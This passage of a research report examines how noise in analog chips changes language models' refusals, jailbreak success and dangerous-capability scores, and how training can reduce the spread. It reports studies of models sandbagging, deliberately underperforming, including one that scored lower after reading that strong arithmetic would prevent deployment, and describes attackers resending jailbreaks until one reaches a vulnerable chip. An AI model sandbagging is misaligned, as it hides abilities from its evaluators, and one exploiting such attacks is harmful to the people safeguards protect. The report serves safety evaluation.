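Refusals can rise or fall after quantization, depending on the details. In *Q-resafe*, harmful replies rose after further training for 4-bit weights with a method called LLM-QAT. When Büchel and colleagues used the same method on Llama-3.2-1B, the model refused more harmful prompts, although its average accuracy fell by about 5 points. When Kadadekar used GPTQ on a Llama model of the same size, also with 4 bits, refusals fell sharply. The prompts and training data differed, so these results don't contradict each other, but they show that neither the 68-point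 fall nor any other figure from quantization can be used as an estimate for analog chips.

Abilities may also fail in a different order. In most of the table's examples, refusals declined before quality did, but on an analog chip, mathematics might fail first. The safety-basin studies suggest that models similar in size to Llama-3-8B would still refuse most plainly harmful requests at a level of noise that lowered its GSM8K score by nearly a third. A strict mathematics test could then reject many chips with adequate refusals, and a perplexity test could miss chips where refusals have weakened.

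The quantization studies show, in several models and with several kinds of error, that a model can still answer ordinary requests well while refusing far less often. A factory that wants to rely on accuracy would therefore first have to run refusal tests on many chips to show that accuracy predicts refusals for its own model and hardware.

Testing refusals directly would probably be simpler. A chip can answer 200 harmful prompts in about the time it takes to solve 200 mathematics problems, and the main extra requirement is a judge to read the replies. The prompt-by-prompt count that Xu and colleagues used would work well here because it would detect a chip that had lost some refusals and gained others while its total stayed the same. An accuracy test would still be worth running first to remove broken chips with little effort.

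## Could an unlucky chip be far worse than the average one?

A factory that tests only some of its chips has to estimate how bad the others could be. In 2022, Yan and colleagues found that image networks can lose nearly all their accuracy even when write-verify keeps every weight close to its target. None of 100,000 random simulations came close to that loss, and the combination of errors that causes it is so improbable that a factory will never produce it by accident. A realistic unlucky chip is more likely to suffer from errors shared across many devices, or from devices that don't respond to writing at all, and the usual simulations leave out both.

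### Searching for the worst errors

Yan and colleagues assumed that write-verify keeps the error of each weight within 0.03 of its target. This is apparently a fraction of the largest weight, since they also describe write-verify as keeping errors below 3 per cent. If so, the limit is strict compared with the errors that IBM measured on phase-change devices, which have standard deviations of about 2 to 8 per cent of the largest weight and no fixed limit. They then posed an optimisation problem:

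minimise, over all possible ΔW, the number of test images that a network with weights W + ΔW classifies correctly

subject to |ΔW_i| ≤ 0.03 for every weight i

This problem is hard to solve directly because the number of correct answers changes in jumps, so a computer can't use it to tell which small change to the weights would help. Yan and colleagues replaced that number with a smoothly changing quantity based on the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score of any other class. They used gradient descent, which normally trains networks, to make the answers worse, and added a penalty for large weight errors. They then adjusted the balance between the two to find the most damaging combination of errors they could within the limit.

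They tried four network designs on four sets of images, in six pairings. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network and images | Digital model | Worst of 100,000 random draws | Worst found by searching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 99.1 | 97.3 | 7.4 |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.3 | 60.1 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.1 | 88.8 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 65.2 | 25.3 | 0.0 |
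| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.8 | 44.0 | 0.0 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 71.6 | 66.4 | 0.1 |

The search was also much faster. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 it took 20 minutes, compared with 90 hours for the random draws.

The worst version of LeNet labelled most images as the same digit. It gave an average probability of 0.90 to its wrong answers but only 0.47 to its right ones, so a monitor that flagged uncertain answers would have missed most of the errors.

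Write-verify would have to be much stricter to help. To keep the worst-case loss of accuracy within 5 per cent, its limit had to fall from 0.03 to 0.009 for LeNet and to 0.003 for ConvNet. For ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, worst-case accuracy stayed below 20 per cent even with a limit of 0.001.

### How likely is the worst combination?

A short calculation explains why the search and the random draws gave such different results. For small errors, the change in one of a network's scores is approximately

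g_1·ΔW_1 + g_2·ΔW_2 + …

where g_i, the gradient, is the amount by which the score changes per unit of change in weight *i*. If the errors are independent and each has standard deviation σ, they partly cancel, and the change in the score has a standard deviation of

σ × √(g_1² + g_2² + …), or σ‖g‖₂ for short

In the worst case, every error is as large as the limit *t* allows and has whichever sign does damage. Nothing cancels, and the change is

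t × (|g_1| + |g_2| + …), or t‖g‖₁

With only four weights, the typical and worst changes in the score are not very different. If each gradient is 1 and each error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.03 and 0.03, each error has a standard deviation of 0.017. The typical change in the score is then 0.035, and the worst is 0.12, about 3.5 times as large.

The gap widens with the square root of the number of weights. If there are *n* weights, the errors are uniform as before, and the gradients follow a bell curve, then

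worst change / typical change ≈ √3 × √(2/π) × √n ≈ 1.38 × √n

The √3 is the ratio of a uniform error's limit to its standard deviation, and √(2/π) is the ratio of the average size of a bell-curve value to its root-mean-square size. For a million weights, the worst case is about 1,400 standard deviations out. For a billion weights, the size of a small chat model, it is about 44,000. To reach the worst case with a million weights, random errors would need the harmful sign on every weight, and the probability of that alone is 1 in 2^1,000,000.

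This calculation treats the network as linear, an approximation that can't hold when the errors destroy the network's accuracy. But it still identifies the harmful direction quite well. Yan, Hu and Shi (2023), in *Compute-in-Memory based Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems*, tested a faster search that moves every weight in small steps according to the sign of its gradient. On the first four pairings in the table, this search reduced accuracy to between 0 and 11.3 per cent, close to the full search's results, and for ConvNet it found an even worse combination of errors.

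The worst combination of errors found by search could still occur if someone chose the errors, such as an attacker who could rewrite individual devices, but it is a poor guide to accidental errors. Even 1 per cent of the worst possible change is about 14 standard deviations from the mean, which has a probability below 10^−40. But 0.1 per cent is only 1.4 standard deviations, and about 8 per cent of chips would exceed that. The practical risk therefore depends on how small a share of the worst change is enough to cause a failure, which can't be determined from the worst case alone.

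The random draws, which involved no search, are more informative here. In the worst of the 100,000 draws, ResNet-18 lost 40 points of accuracy on Tiny ImageNet. Yan and colleagues give the worst draw but not the average one, so we can't tell from their comparison whether that chip was exceptionally unlucky or most chips lost a lot of accuracy.

### A percentile instead of the worst case

In 2022, Yan and colleagues concluded that for safety-critical uses it may be necessary to test every programmed chip, because a random sample could miss a disastrous one. A year later, Yan, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Realistic Worst-Case Performance of NVCiM DNN Accelerators*, put the probability of the searched-for worst case below 10^−100 and said that engineers can safely ignore it in ordinary conditions. They proposed a different measure, the k-th percentile performance, which is the score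 below which only the worst *k* per cent of chips fall. Formally, it is the value z_k for which

P(score ≤ z_k) = k / 100

If the first-percentile accuracy is 91 per cent, then 99 chips in 100 are more accurate than that. To estimate it, a researcher simulates many chips, sorts their scores from lowest to highest, and reads off the score 1 per cent of the way up the list. With 10,000 simulated chips, that is the hundredth-lowest score. In these tests, the estimate was accurate to within 0.9 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence.

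*When Small Variations Become Big Failures* (Qin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) discusses both the worst case and the percentile. It attributes the worst case to "rare but plausible" combinations of errors, which is hard to reconcile with a probability below 10^−100. It later calls such combinations exceedingly rare and recommends the percentile for practical use. The percentile is the better guide to what a factory will produce, and it can still be alarming.

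For LeNet without special training, the first-percentile accuracy was 93.3 per cent when the typical weight error was about 1.4 per cent of the largest weight, 70.7 per cent when it was 2.7 per cent, and 19.8 per cent when it was 5.5 per cent. (These are the per-weight equivalents of the paper's per-device errors.) IBM's measured errors cover much of this range. However, the same group's worst LeNet chip in 100,000 had an accuracy of 97.3 per cent when no error exceeded 3 per cent, so the results must depend a good deal on the training method and error model.

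If the refusal rates of Büchel and colleagues' simulated chips follow a bell curve, the first percentile is 2.33 standard deviations below the average.

| Model | Digital refusal rate | Average chip | First-percentile chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini, unmodified | 82.0% | 73.3% | about 58% |
| Phi-3-mini, hardware-aware | 81.5% | 80.7% | about 75% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, unmodified | 77.0% | 79.1% | about 59% |
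| Llama-3.2-1B, hardware-aware | 88.5% | 87.5% | about 82% |

By these estimates, one unmodified chip in a hundred has a refusal rate on harmful prompts at least 15 percentage points below the average chip's. That gap is larger than the one between the digital model and the average chip, though still far from total failure.

The last column is uncertain because each standard deviation comes from only ten draws. For unmodified Phi-3-mini, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 4.6 to 12.2 points, which would put the first percentile from about 63 down to 45 per cent. Extending the bell curve to one chip in a million gives refusal rates of about 41 per cent for Phi-3-mini and 38 per cent for Llama, but ten draws provide almost no evidence about chips that rare.

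A percentile also doesn't measure how badly the chips below it perform. If a company sells a million chips, 10,000 of them fall below the first percentile, and those chips could refuse slightly less often than the limit or hardly at all. A company selling that many would need a much smaller *k* and many more simulations to estimate that percentile.

### Errors that many devices share

Both the search and the random draws treat each device's error as independent. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, because manufacturing variations are correlated between neighbouring devices and across larger areas.

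A simulation with independent errors makes all chips almost equally noisy. The simulated chips differ in which weights are too high and which too low, but across a billion weights, the overall size of the errors varies by only about 0.002 per cent from chip to chip. But a real chip might have, say, a faulty programming circuit that makes all its errors twice as large, which could take a model with 7 billion weights past the edge of its safety basin.

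A simulation could include such chips by first drawing a noise level, then drawing the individual errors at that level. *Variance-Aware Noisy Training* (2025) does this during training, because the usual method assumes that noise stays the same over time and across devices.

Errors can also have the same sign across many devices, and then they may add up instead of averaging out. Suppose a chip computes an output as the current in one column minus the current in another. The first column has 100 active devices and the second has 90. Each device should carry 1 microamp, so the correct output is 10 microamps. The table compares three kinds of 3 per cent error, first with this number of devices and then with ten times as many.

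| Error | Output error, 100 and 90 devices | Output error, 1,000 and 900 devices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| independent in every device, typically 3% | typically 4.1% | typically 1.3% |
| all devices in both columns 3% too high | 3% | 3% |
| all devices in the first column 3% too high | 30% | 30% |

Using more devices reduces the effect of independent errors but not of shared ones. Because one column's output is subtracted from the other's, a shift in only one column is dangerous, while a shift shared by both is easy to correct.

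Semenova, Porte and colleagues (2019), in *Fundamental aspects of noise in analog-hardware neural networks*, found the same contrast in a whole network. They calculated and simulated how noise travels through layers of 200 artificial neurons, using noise levels from an optical neural network they had built. Each neuron averaged the previous layer, which reduced independent noise to about 7 per cent of its original strength (1/√200) but left noise shared by all 200 neurons at full strength. They concluded that designers can mostly ignore independent noise inside such a network but not shared noise.

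That conclusion is too strong for language models, because all the connections in the simulated network were positive. With a mixture of positive and negative weights, a shared error can cancel too. *Noise mitigation strategies in physical feedforward neural networks*, a later analysis of the same problem, gives a condition for this: the 2022 paper shows that if both kinds of noise are equally strong, shared noise does more damage when

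n × (average weight)² > average of the squared weights

where *n* is the number of neurons feeding into the next layer. With 1,000 neurons, the average weight only has to exceed about 3 per cent of the root-mean-square weight. Even a slight imbalance between positive and negative weights therefore makes shared noise the larger problem. Both analyses deal with noise in the neurons' outputs, and errors in stored weights would follow a similar rule with gradients in place of weights.

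Shared errors also make extreme outcomes much easier to reach. With a million independent errors, the worst case is 1,400 standard deviations from the mean. But if a temperature change shifts all the conductances in a fixed pattern, the errors depend on a single random number. If that number is uniformly distributed, its most extreme value is 1.7 standard deviations from the mean, and many chips would come close to it. The worst result from that pattern is probably far milder than the result of the combination found by searching for the most harmful errors, because the pattern has no particular tendency to harm the model.

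Write-verify removes most shared shifts present during writing, but it can't correct for later changes in temperature or supply voltage, which *Improving Analog Neural Network Robustness* (2024) lists among the main sources of shared noise. It also can't correct for errors in the checking circuit. If that circuit reads every device 2 per cent too low, write-verify will set every device about 2 per cent too high.

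### What measurements of real arrays show

Few measurements of correlation have been published, but IBM's 64-core phase-change chip provides some evidence. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) reports how many of the 65,536 cells in each core could reach both a low and a high conductance. On 63 cores, more than 99 per cent could. On the remaining core, 98.4 per cent could, so about 1,050 cells failed.

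If 1 per cent of cells failed independently, a core would have about 655 failures, with a standard deviation of about 25. The outlier is more than 15 standard deviations above that, so its extra failures almost certainly have a common cause. A model with a billion weights would fill about 15,000 cores of this size. If one core in 64 were weak, each copy of the model would have roughly 240 weak cores, and the affected layers would vary from chip to chip. But one chip is too little evidence to estimate how common weak cores are.

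The same chip has one analog-to-digital converter for each line of 256 cells, so an error in a converter's scale affects 256 weights together unless calibration removes it. *Memristor Crossbar Circuits Implementing Equilibrium Propagation for On-Device Learning* notes that measured conductances also vary between wafers and production lots. Chips from one wafer could therefore share a weakness that a test of chips from another wafer would miss.

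Stuck devices don't fit the bell curve either. *Hardware-aware Training Techniques for Improving Robustness of Ex-Situ Neural Network Transfer* (2023) draws on measurements of 320 RRAM devices in five small crossbars, where the conductances of devices stuck in the high-resistance state failed a standard statistical test for a bell curve. Stuck devices can also occur together. *CRAFT* (2023) cites experiments on manufactured RRAM arrays in which stuck devices were sometimes scattered and sometimes filled an entire row or column.

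The evidence on how much damage stuck devices do comes from simulations of small image networks. In *Defects Mitigation in Resistive Crossbars for Analog Vector Matrix Multiplication* (2019), accuracy on handwritten digits fell from about 95 to about 50 per cent when a tenth of the devices were stuck. Sawal (2024), in *Stuck-at Faults in ReRAM Neuromorphic Circuit Array and their Correction*, compared several patterns of defects and found that accuracy could fall significantly when some columns had more defects than others. This makes sense because 256 stuck devices in one column make that column's output useless, while the same number spread over 256 columns leave each output with one wrong term out of many.

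*CRAFT* reports a far worse result, in which ResNet-18 did no better than guessing once more than two bits in a million were stuck. That figure probably doesn't apply to analog storage. When a chip stores a weight as separate bits, one stuck bit can change the weight enormously, but a stuck analog device can only change it to another value within the device's normal range. Nobody appears to have tested how stuck devices or failed columns affect refusals.

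Spreading each weight over two devices offers some protection, because a working device can partly compensate for a stuck one. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) argues that this squares the failure rate, so if 1 per cent of devices are stuck, only 0.01 per cent of weights fail. The argument requires the two devices to fail independently. If one stuck device in ten had a stuck partner, 0.1 per cent of weights would fail, ten times as many. If both devices were in a row that failed, the pairing would give no protection.

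Factories can find many of these faults without prompting the model. *Defects Mitigation in Resistive Crossbars for Analog Vector Matrix Multiplication* reports that a standard sequence of reads and writes can detect stuck devices. Le Gallo and colleagues wrote random weights to each core, sent it 2,048 random inputs, and compared the results with the exact answers. This test would reveal an unusually noisy core. Neither check would identify a chip whose errors are all of normal size but happen to weaken its refusals. On the bell-curve estimate above, one unmodified Phi-3-mini chip in a hundred would refuse fewer than about 58 per cent of the harmful prompts for this reason alone, and the factory would have to test the chip's replies to find it.

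## Do red-team and dangerous-capability results carry over to the chips?

Even one successful prompt matters in red-teaming, unlike in a refusal test. Developers also test for dangerous capabilities, such as planning a cyberattack, and often treat the score as an upper limit on what the model can do when they decide which safeguards it needs.

Nobody appears to have run red-team or dangerous-capability evaluations on a chat model running on analog hardware. Indirect evidence suggests that attack prompts tuned to the digital model will fail on many chips, and that some prompts that failed on the digital model will work on a few chips. Noise in the weights usually lowers capability scores, but it can raise them if the model was underperforming.

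### Attacks on a physical chip

An attacker can make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that a person would still label it correctly. In *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks of this kind on IBM's 64-core phase-change chip, using a small network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. One attack uses the network's gradients, and the other two use only its outputs. The success rate was the share of correctly classified pictures that the network got wrong after the attack.

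All three attacks succeeded most often on the original digital network and least often on the physical chip. Hardware-aware training gave some of this protection even without noise, and rounding the weights to 4 bits on digital hardware added a little more. The results are curves over a range of attack strengths, so no single figure describes the gain.

Earlier simulations had suggested the same, including those in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks* (Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020). *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* (2025) also finds that training with simulated hardware errors improves robustness, even if the designer knows little about the errors the chip will have.

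The main comparison favoured the physical chip, because Lammie and colleagues made its attack pictures on a simulated chip, whereas they made those for every other version of the network on the version under attack. They therefore repeated two of the attacks on 1,000 pictures with full access to the hardware. These attacks worked better than those made on the simulated chip, but not as well as attacks on the 4-bit digital version.

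The chip gained this protection but lost some accuracy, scoring 84.3 per cent on unaltered pictures where the original network scored 88.4 per cent. To find out which kind of noise protected the network, Lammie and colleagues simulated one kind at a time, adjusting each so that it lowered accuracy by the same amount. Noise added to the output of each column gave more protection than noise in the weights. On average, it made no difference whether the errors stayed fixed, like programming noise, or kept changing, like read noise. Weight noise alone matched the chip's protection only when it was strong enough to lower accuracy by about 5 per cent. Lammie and colleagues expect the protection to shrink as engineers make analog chips more precise.

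The researchers also simulated RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million weights, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. An attack that changes words succeeded less often on the simulated chip than on the digital versions. RoBERTa doesn't refuse requests, so this is only weak evidence about chat models.

Attacks are probably partly specific to a chip and partly transferable. Lammie and colleagues found that pictures made on a simulated chip worked about as well on a physical one, although its weight errors were different. Making the pictures on the physical chip did help. They argue that an attack made for one chip is specific to that chip and therefore of little use against many chips at once, but this seems too strong given these results and the fact that they tested only one physical chip.

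### Jailbreaks tuned to one set of weights

The chat-model equivalent of an altered picture is a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past the model's refusals. Some jailbreaks are written in ordinary language, and others are found by an automatic search against a particular model. Peng and colleagues, who mapped the safety basin, also tested published jailbreaks on Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B while moving the weights in a random direction. Some slightly altered copies resisted the jailbreaks much better than the originals.

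The evidence for Llama 2 is very thin. The collection had only six prompts known to work on it, so each accounts for 17 percentage points of the success rate, and only four worked when they were tested. The steps between altered copies were about 5 per cent of each layer's size, so the noise estimated earlier for a typical chip, about 15 per cent, would be roughly three steps from the original.

Automatically optimised prompts are also sensitive to changes in their own text. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that randomly changing 10 per cent of the characters reduced the success rate of one such attack to below 1 per cent. A likely reason for both results is that an automatic search finds prompts that only just work, so a small disturbance stops them. A jailbreak in ordinary language, such as a persuasive role-play, doesn't depend on the exact weights in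 this way and may carry over to chips more reliably.

The way jailbreaks are selected also makes altered models look safer than they are. Researchers collect jailbreaks that work on the original weights, so changing the weights can stop most of them from working but can make few start working. But the prompts that red-teamers tried and discarded all failed on the digital model, so noise can only make them more successful. Peng and colleagues report only the overall success rate, which doesn't show whether either of the two failed Llama 2 prompts worked on an altered copy.

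Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers could design prompts to work on several altered copies of a model at once. Noise would protect much less against such prompts, so a red team that tests only existing jailbreaks on noisy models would overestimate how safe the chips are.

### One failed prompt and many chips

Suppose that a prompt fails on the digital model but works on a share *p* of programmed chips. If the chips' errors are independent, the chance that it works on at least one of *N* chips is

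1 − (1 − p)^N

because each chip resists it with probability 1 − p. A prompt that works on one chip in a thousand has a 63 per cent chance of working on at least one of a thousand chips. On average it works on *pN* of them, which in this case is one.

Nobody has measured *p* for a real jailbreak, but we can roughly estimate it using the refusal margin. The table shows how *p* depends on the digital model's margin if a prompt's margin varies across chips along a bell curve centred on the digital value. Margins are in standard deviations of the variation between chips.

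| Digital model's margin | Share of chips on which the prompt works | Chance of at least one in 100 chips | Chance of at least one in 10,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 90% | almost 100% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | 13% | almost 100% |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.003% | 0.3% | 27% |

If noise also lowers the average margin, as it seems to have done for Phi-3-mini, the shares of vulnerable chips will be higher. Errors common to many chips, for example because the chips come from the same wafer, would make the formula less accurate. Vulnerable chips would then tend to cluster, so a company might have none or a great many.

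The harm also depends on how users reach the chips. Someone who owns one device and tries one prompt succeeds with probability *p*. If a cloud service sends each request to a randomly chosen chip, an attacker can repeat the same prompt until it reaches a vulnerable chip. Limiting repeated attempts would help, as would always sending each user to the same chip.

Red-teamers also try many prompts, and the same formula applies to them. If each of 500 prompts works on 0.13 per cent of chips, independently of the others, 49 per cent of chips are vulnerable to at least one. The true share is probably lower, because the spread in refusal rates between simulated chips suggests that some chips are more likely to comply across many prompts. Each vulnerable chip would then be vulnerable to more prompts.

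A red team can reduce this uncertainty by saving its failed prompts and rerunning them on simulated chips. The prompts that the digital model narrowly refused are the most useful to rerun.

### Can noise reveal a hidden ability?

Random errors usually make a model less capable, as the simulated chips' mathematics scores showed, so a dangerous-capability score from the digital model would be a cautious estimate for the chips. The exception is a model that sandbags, meaning it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. If noise disrupts the sandbagging more than the ability itself, the chips score higher than the digital model.

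Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tested whether this happens. They told some models to answer badly and used others trained to do so unless the prompt contained a password. They then added Gaussian noise to the weights at many strengths, usually with five random draws, and divided the best score at any strength by the score without noise. The table gives this ratio for WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

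| Model | Cause of underperformance | Ratio when underperforming | Ratio when performing normally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | instruction | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Mistral-7B | instruction | 2.48 | 1.05 |
| Phi-3-mini | instruction | 1.76 | 1.05 |
| Phi-3-medium | instruction | 2.58 | 1.05 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | instruction | 2.04 | 1.05 |
| Mistral-7B | training with a password | 3.12 | 1.01 |

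These ratios exaggerate what would happen on a typical chip, because each one comes from the best of many altered copies. Choosing the best copy probably also explains why models that performed normally seemed to improve slightly.

Multiple-choice scores can also rise when a model recovers no knowledge. The Phi-3 models were instructed to get the vast majority of answers wrong, and on a set of school science questions, Phi-3-medium's best score was about ten times its original score. The original score must therefore have been below 10 per cent. Random guessing among four options would give 25 per cent, so noise that merely made the model guess would have more than doubled its score.

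A test with Mistral Large avoids this issue because it used mathematics problems without answer options. The prompt asked the model to do its best, but it then read a note saying that its developers would not deploy it if it did too well at arithmetic. Without noise, the model solved 66.6 per cent of 30 problems, while two noisy copies solved all 30. The written reasoning of those two copies didn't mention the incentive to do badly.

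*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found a much weaker effect. The UK AI Security Institute led the study, in which one team trained versions of Llama-3.3-70B to underperform unless given a password and tried to hide this from another team. Noise improved the best score by an average of 9.4 per cent on tasks where the models were underperforming and 3.8 per cent where they were not. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it was too inconsistent to identify the underperforming models reliably. Taylor and colleagues had seen scores roughly double in models that were only instructed to underperform, so trained underperformance may be harder to disrupt. But the password-trained Mistral-7B in the table improved even more than the instructed models, so the training method probably matters too.

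### From added noise to analog chips

The noise in some of these experiments differed from programming noise. Tice and colleagues added an independent error to every weight in the models instructed to underperform, but for the password-trained models and Mistral Large they used a faster method that adds noise through small adapter matrices. Taylor and colleagues also used adapters. Adapter noise produces correlated errors within a layer, whereas the programming errors of different devices are mostly independent.

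The noise may also differ in strength. On a general-knowledge test, scores rose most when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.0012 for the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B and 0.0004 for Mistral-7B. If a typical weight is about 0.02, as assumed earlier for a Qwen model, these errors are about 6 and 2 per cent of its size. A chip with errors of 15 per cent might disrupt the sandbagging but also remove much of the ability the model was hiding.

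One of Tice and colleagues' experiments more closely resembles testing a group of chips. They drew 100 sets of random errors at a fixed noise strength, and the best score kept rising as they included more draws. A user with access to many chips could likewise look for the one that performs best on a dangerous task. An average over chips would hide that chip's score, so an evaluator should also report the highest score.

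These results show that when a digital model scores low, a noisy copy of it can sometimes score higher. Nobody appears to have tested whether analog hardware reveals hidden abilities in this way. The risk that a chip will outscore the digital model is greatest when the digital score is low because something suppresses an ability the model still has. Taylor and colleagues removed the suppression more reliably by training the model on a single correct example from the test. This restored full performance in all their underperforming models, although it sometimes improved normal models too. A developer could use this training to get a more trustworthy digital score, then run the test on simulated chips to check whether any exceed it.

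### Knowledge that returns after rounding

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model by training it further, which researchers call unlearning. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) shows that quantizing the model can bring the knowledge back. *QUAIL* (2026) attributes this to how little unlearning changes the weights. If rounding allows only the values 0.5 and 0.6, for example, an original weight of 0.52 and an unlearned weight of 0.54 both become 0.5, so the change disappears.

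Programming noise doesn't undo unlearning in this way. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, the chips' values for that weight scatter around 0.54. The noise may be larger than the change in any one weight, but the changes across many weights still push the model in the same direction. Noise could still disrupt the unlearning by chance, as it disrupts sandbagging.

However, some analog chips, such as the IBM and Micron flash chip and TetraMem's MLX300, also need rounded weights, so unlearned knowledge could return on them even without noise. Newer unlearning methods differ in how well they withstand rounding. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its method kept hazardous knowledge suppressed on WMDP at both 8 and 4 bits. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), rounding to 4 bits raised a measure of remembered facts from removed news articles by 9.4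 points, to 28.8, but lowered it for removed books. If every chip uses the same rounding rule, a developer can check for returned knowledge by testing the rounded digital model once, before adding simulated noise.

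## What reduces the spread, and does it last as the chip ages?

Engineers have several ways to make analog chips match the digital model and each other more closely, but they have tested nearly all of them on accuracy alone. The exception is further training of the model, which made refusal rates much more similar from chip to chip in simulation. That result applies only to freshly written chips. Stored conductances keep changing for years, and nobody appears to have tested refusals on an aged chip, real or simulated.

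### Writing the weights more precisely

A tighter write-verify tolerance reduces programming noise, and simulations by Büchel and colleagues suggest how much that could affect accuracy and the spread between chips. In one set of runs with the noise measured on IBM's chip, the unmodified Phi-3-mini averaged 62.9 per cent on nine accuracy benchmarks, and the standard deviation between chips on a single benchmark was typically 2.6 points. With 1.5 times as much noise, the average fell to 50.1 per cent and the typical standard deviation rose to 7.0 points.

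But a tighter tolerance takes more pulses, which use time and energy and wear out the devices. Tightening also stops helping once the tolerance is smaller than the noise in the reading that ends the loop.

SWIM (selective write-verify), which Qin and colleagues describe, saves pulses by checking only the weights where an error would do the most harm. The ranking starts from the network's loss, the quantity that training minimises. If a weight is off by δ, the loss changes by about

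g·δ + ½·h·δ²

where g is the slope of the loss at that weight and h is its curvature. Errors centred on zero cancel in the first term on average, so the expected rise is ½·h·σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the error. Suppose four weights have curvatures of 100, 10, 1 and 1. Checking only the first removes up to 89 per cent of the expected rise for a quarter of the work.

The programming circuit checks devices in ranked order, one row or group at a time, and stops when the network reaches the required accuracy. Simpler rules, such as checking the largest weights first, poorly predicted which errors reduce accuracy. Qin and colleagues compare the number of write cycles with the number needed to check every device, but their 2026 summary gives no figure for the reduction.

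SWIM could be risky for refusals because it ranks weights by their effect on accuracy, so it might not check the weights that refusals depend on. Those weights would also keep the shared manufacturing shifts that write-verify normally removes. A developer could instead rank the weights using the model's loss on refusals of harmful prompts, but nobody appears to have tried this.

### Calibrating converters and columns

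Calibration corrects errors that affect a whole column. The operator sends known inputs through the array, compares the outputs with the correct answers, and fits a straight line relating the two. If a column returns 11.5 when the answer is 10 and 49.5 when it is 50, its outputs are 0.95 times the right value plus 2. The chip can then subtract 2 from each output and divide by 0.95.

A single scale and offset cannot correct programming noise, because the error depends on which devices receive voltage. Two inputs that should both give 10 might give 9.6 and 10.5. Büchel and colleagues therefore treat calibration and further training as complementary. Their refusal tests left out column errors, so calibration would not reduce the spread they found.

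### Training the model to tolerate errors

Büchel and colleagues carried out their hardware-aware training in four steps.

1. The original model wrote the training text itself. Starting from nothing, it picked each token at random according to its own probabilities, in passages of 4,096 tokens, until it had produced 20 billion. This avoided the need for the original training text, which developers rarely publish.
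2. A copy of the model read this text with random errors added to its weights. Each error had a standard deviation of 2 per cent (Phi-3-mini) or 3 per cent (Llama-3.2-1B) of the largest weight in the same channel, meaning the weights that feed one output. The program also rounded each layer's inputs and outputs to 8 bits.
3. Training adjusted the copy so that its next-token probabilities moved closer to the original's, a method called distillation. The program applied each adjustment to the weights without the added errors.
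4. After every adjustment, the program clipped outliers. Any weight further from zero than a set multiple of its channel's standard deviation moved back to that limit. Multiples between 2 and 3.5 worked best.

The training took 230 hours on 96 graphics processors for Phi-3-mini and 90 hours for Llama. Distillation, in which the model learns to imitate the original, was essential. In a smaller trial on a billion tokens of web text, the model averaged 67.0 per cent with distillation and 58.9 per cent when it learned to predict the text itself.

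The training also helped with errors it had not simulated. At 1.5 times the measured noise, the hardware-aware Phi-3-mini averaged 63.2 per cent, with a typical standard deviation of only 1.3 points. With a noise model taken from RRAM devices, it averaged 65.6 per cent, compared with 59.7 for the unmodified version.

Refusal rates also varied less between chips, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points instead of 7 to 9. The training was not designed to achieve this, and the self-written text probably contained few refusals because it began without any user request. Adding harmful requests and the original model's refusals to the training text might reduce the variation further, but could also increase over-refusal.

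### Why clipping helped more than added noise

Researchers had generally assumed that most of the benefit came from the added noise. Büchel and colleagues tested this on Phi-3-mini with 10 billion training tokens. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Version | Without chip noise | With chip noise | Points lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 70.03 | 62.92 | 7.11 |
| Retrained with clipping | 68.16 | 65.44 | 2.72 |
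| Retrained with clipping and added noise | 67.97 | 65.96 | 2.01 |

Clipping helps because it removes the outliers that make the noise larger relative to all the other weights. If it reduces the largest weight from five times a typical weight to three times, an error of 3 per cent of the largest weight falls from 15 to 9 per cent of a typical weight.

The table doesn't fully isolate the effect of clipping, because the clipped model, unlike the original, also had distillation and training with rounding. But a test without retraining supports the explanation. When Büchel and colleagues split the original model's weights into blocks of 512 by 512 and gave each block its own scale, outliers affected fewer other weights. Average accuracy under noise rose from 62.9 to 64.7 per cent, and the typical standard deviation between chips fell from 2.6 to about 1.5 points. The same change had no effect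 on the hardware-aware model, which had few outliers left.

### Training for the worse chips

Ordinary noise training mainly improves the average chip. TRICE, a method from Qin and colleagues, instead aims to raise the k-th percentile, the score that only the worst k per cent of chips fall below. It right-censors the training noise, replacing any error above a cut-off with the cut-off value. A cut-off of one standard deviation changes about 16 per cent of draws and leaves negative errors unchanged.

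The reasoning behind TRICE is that rare, very large errors can dominate the training updates without improving the percentile. Qin and colleagues report that TRICE consistently raised percentile accuracy across models and noise strengths, and it needs no extra hardware. Targeting a percentile suits safety because a developer usually cares more about the chips with the lowest refusal rates than about the average chip. Nobody appears to have used TRICE to raise a percentile of the refusal rate.

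### Adapters that leave the analog weights alone

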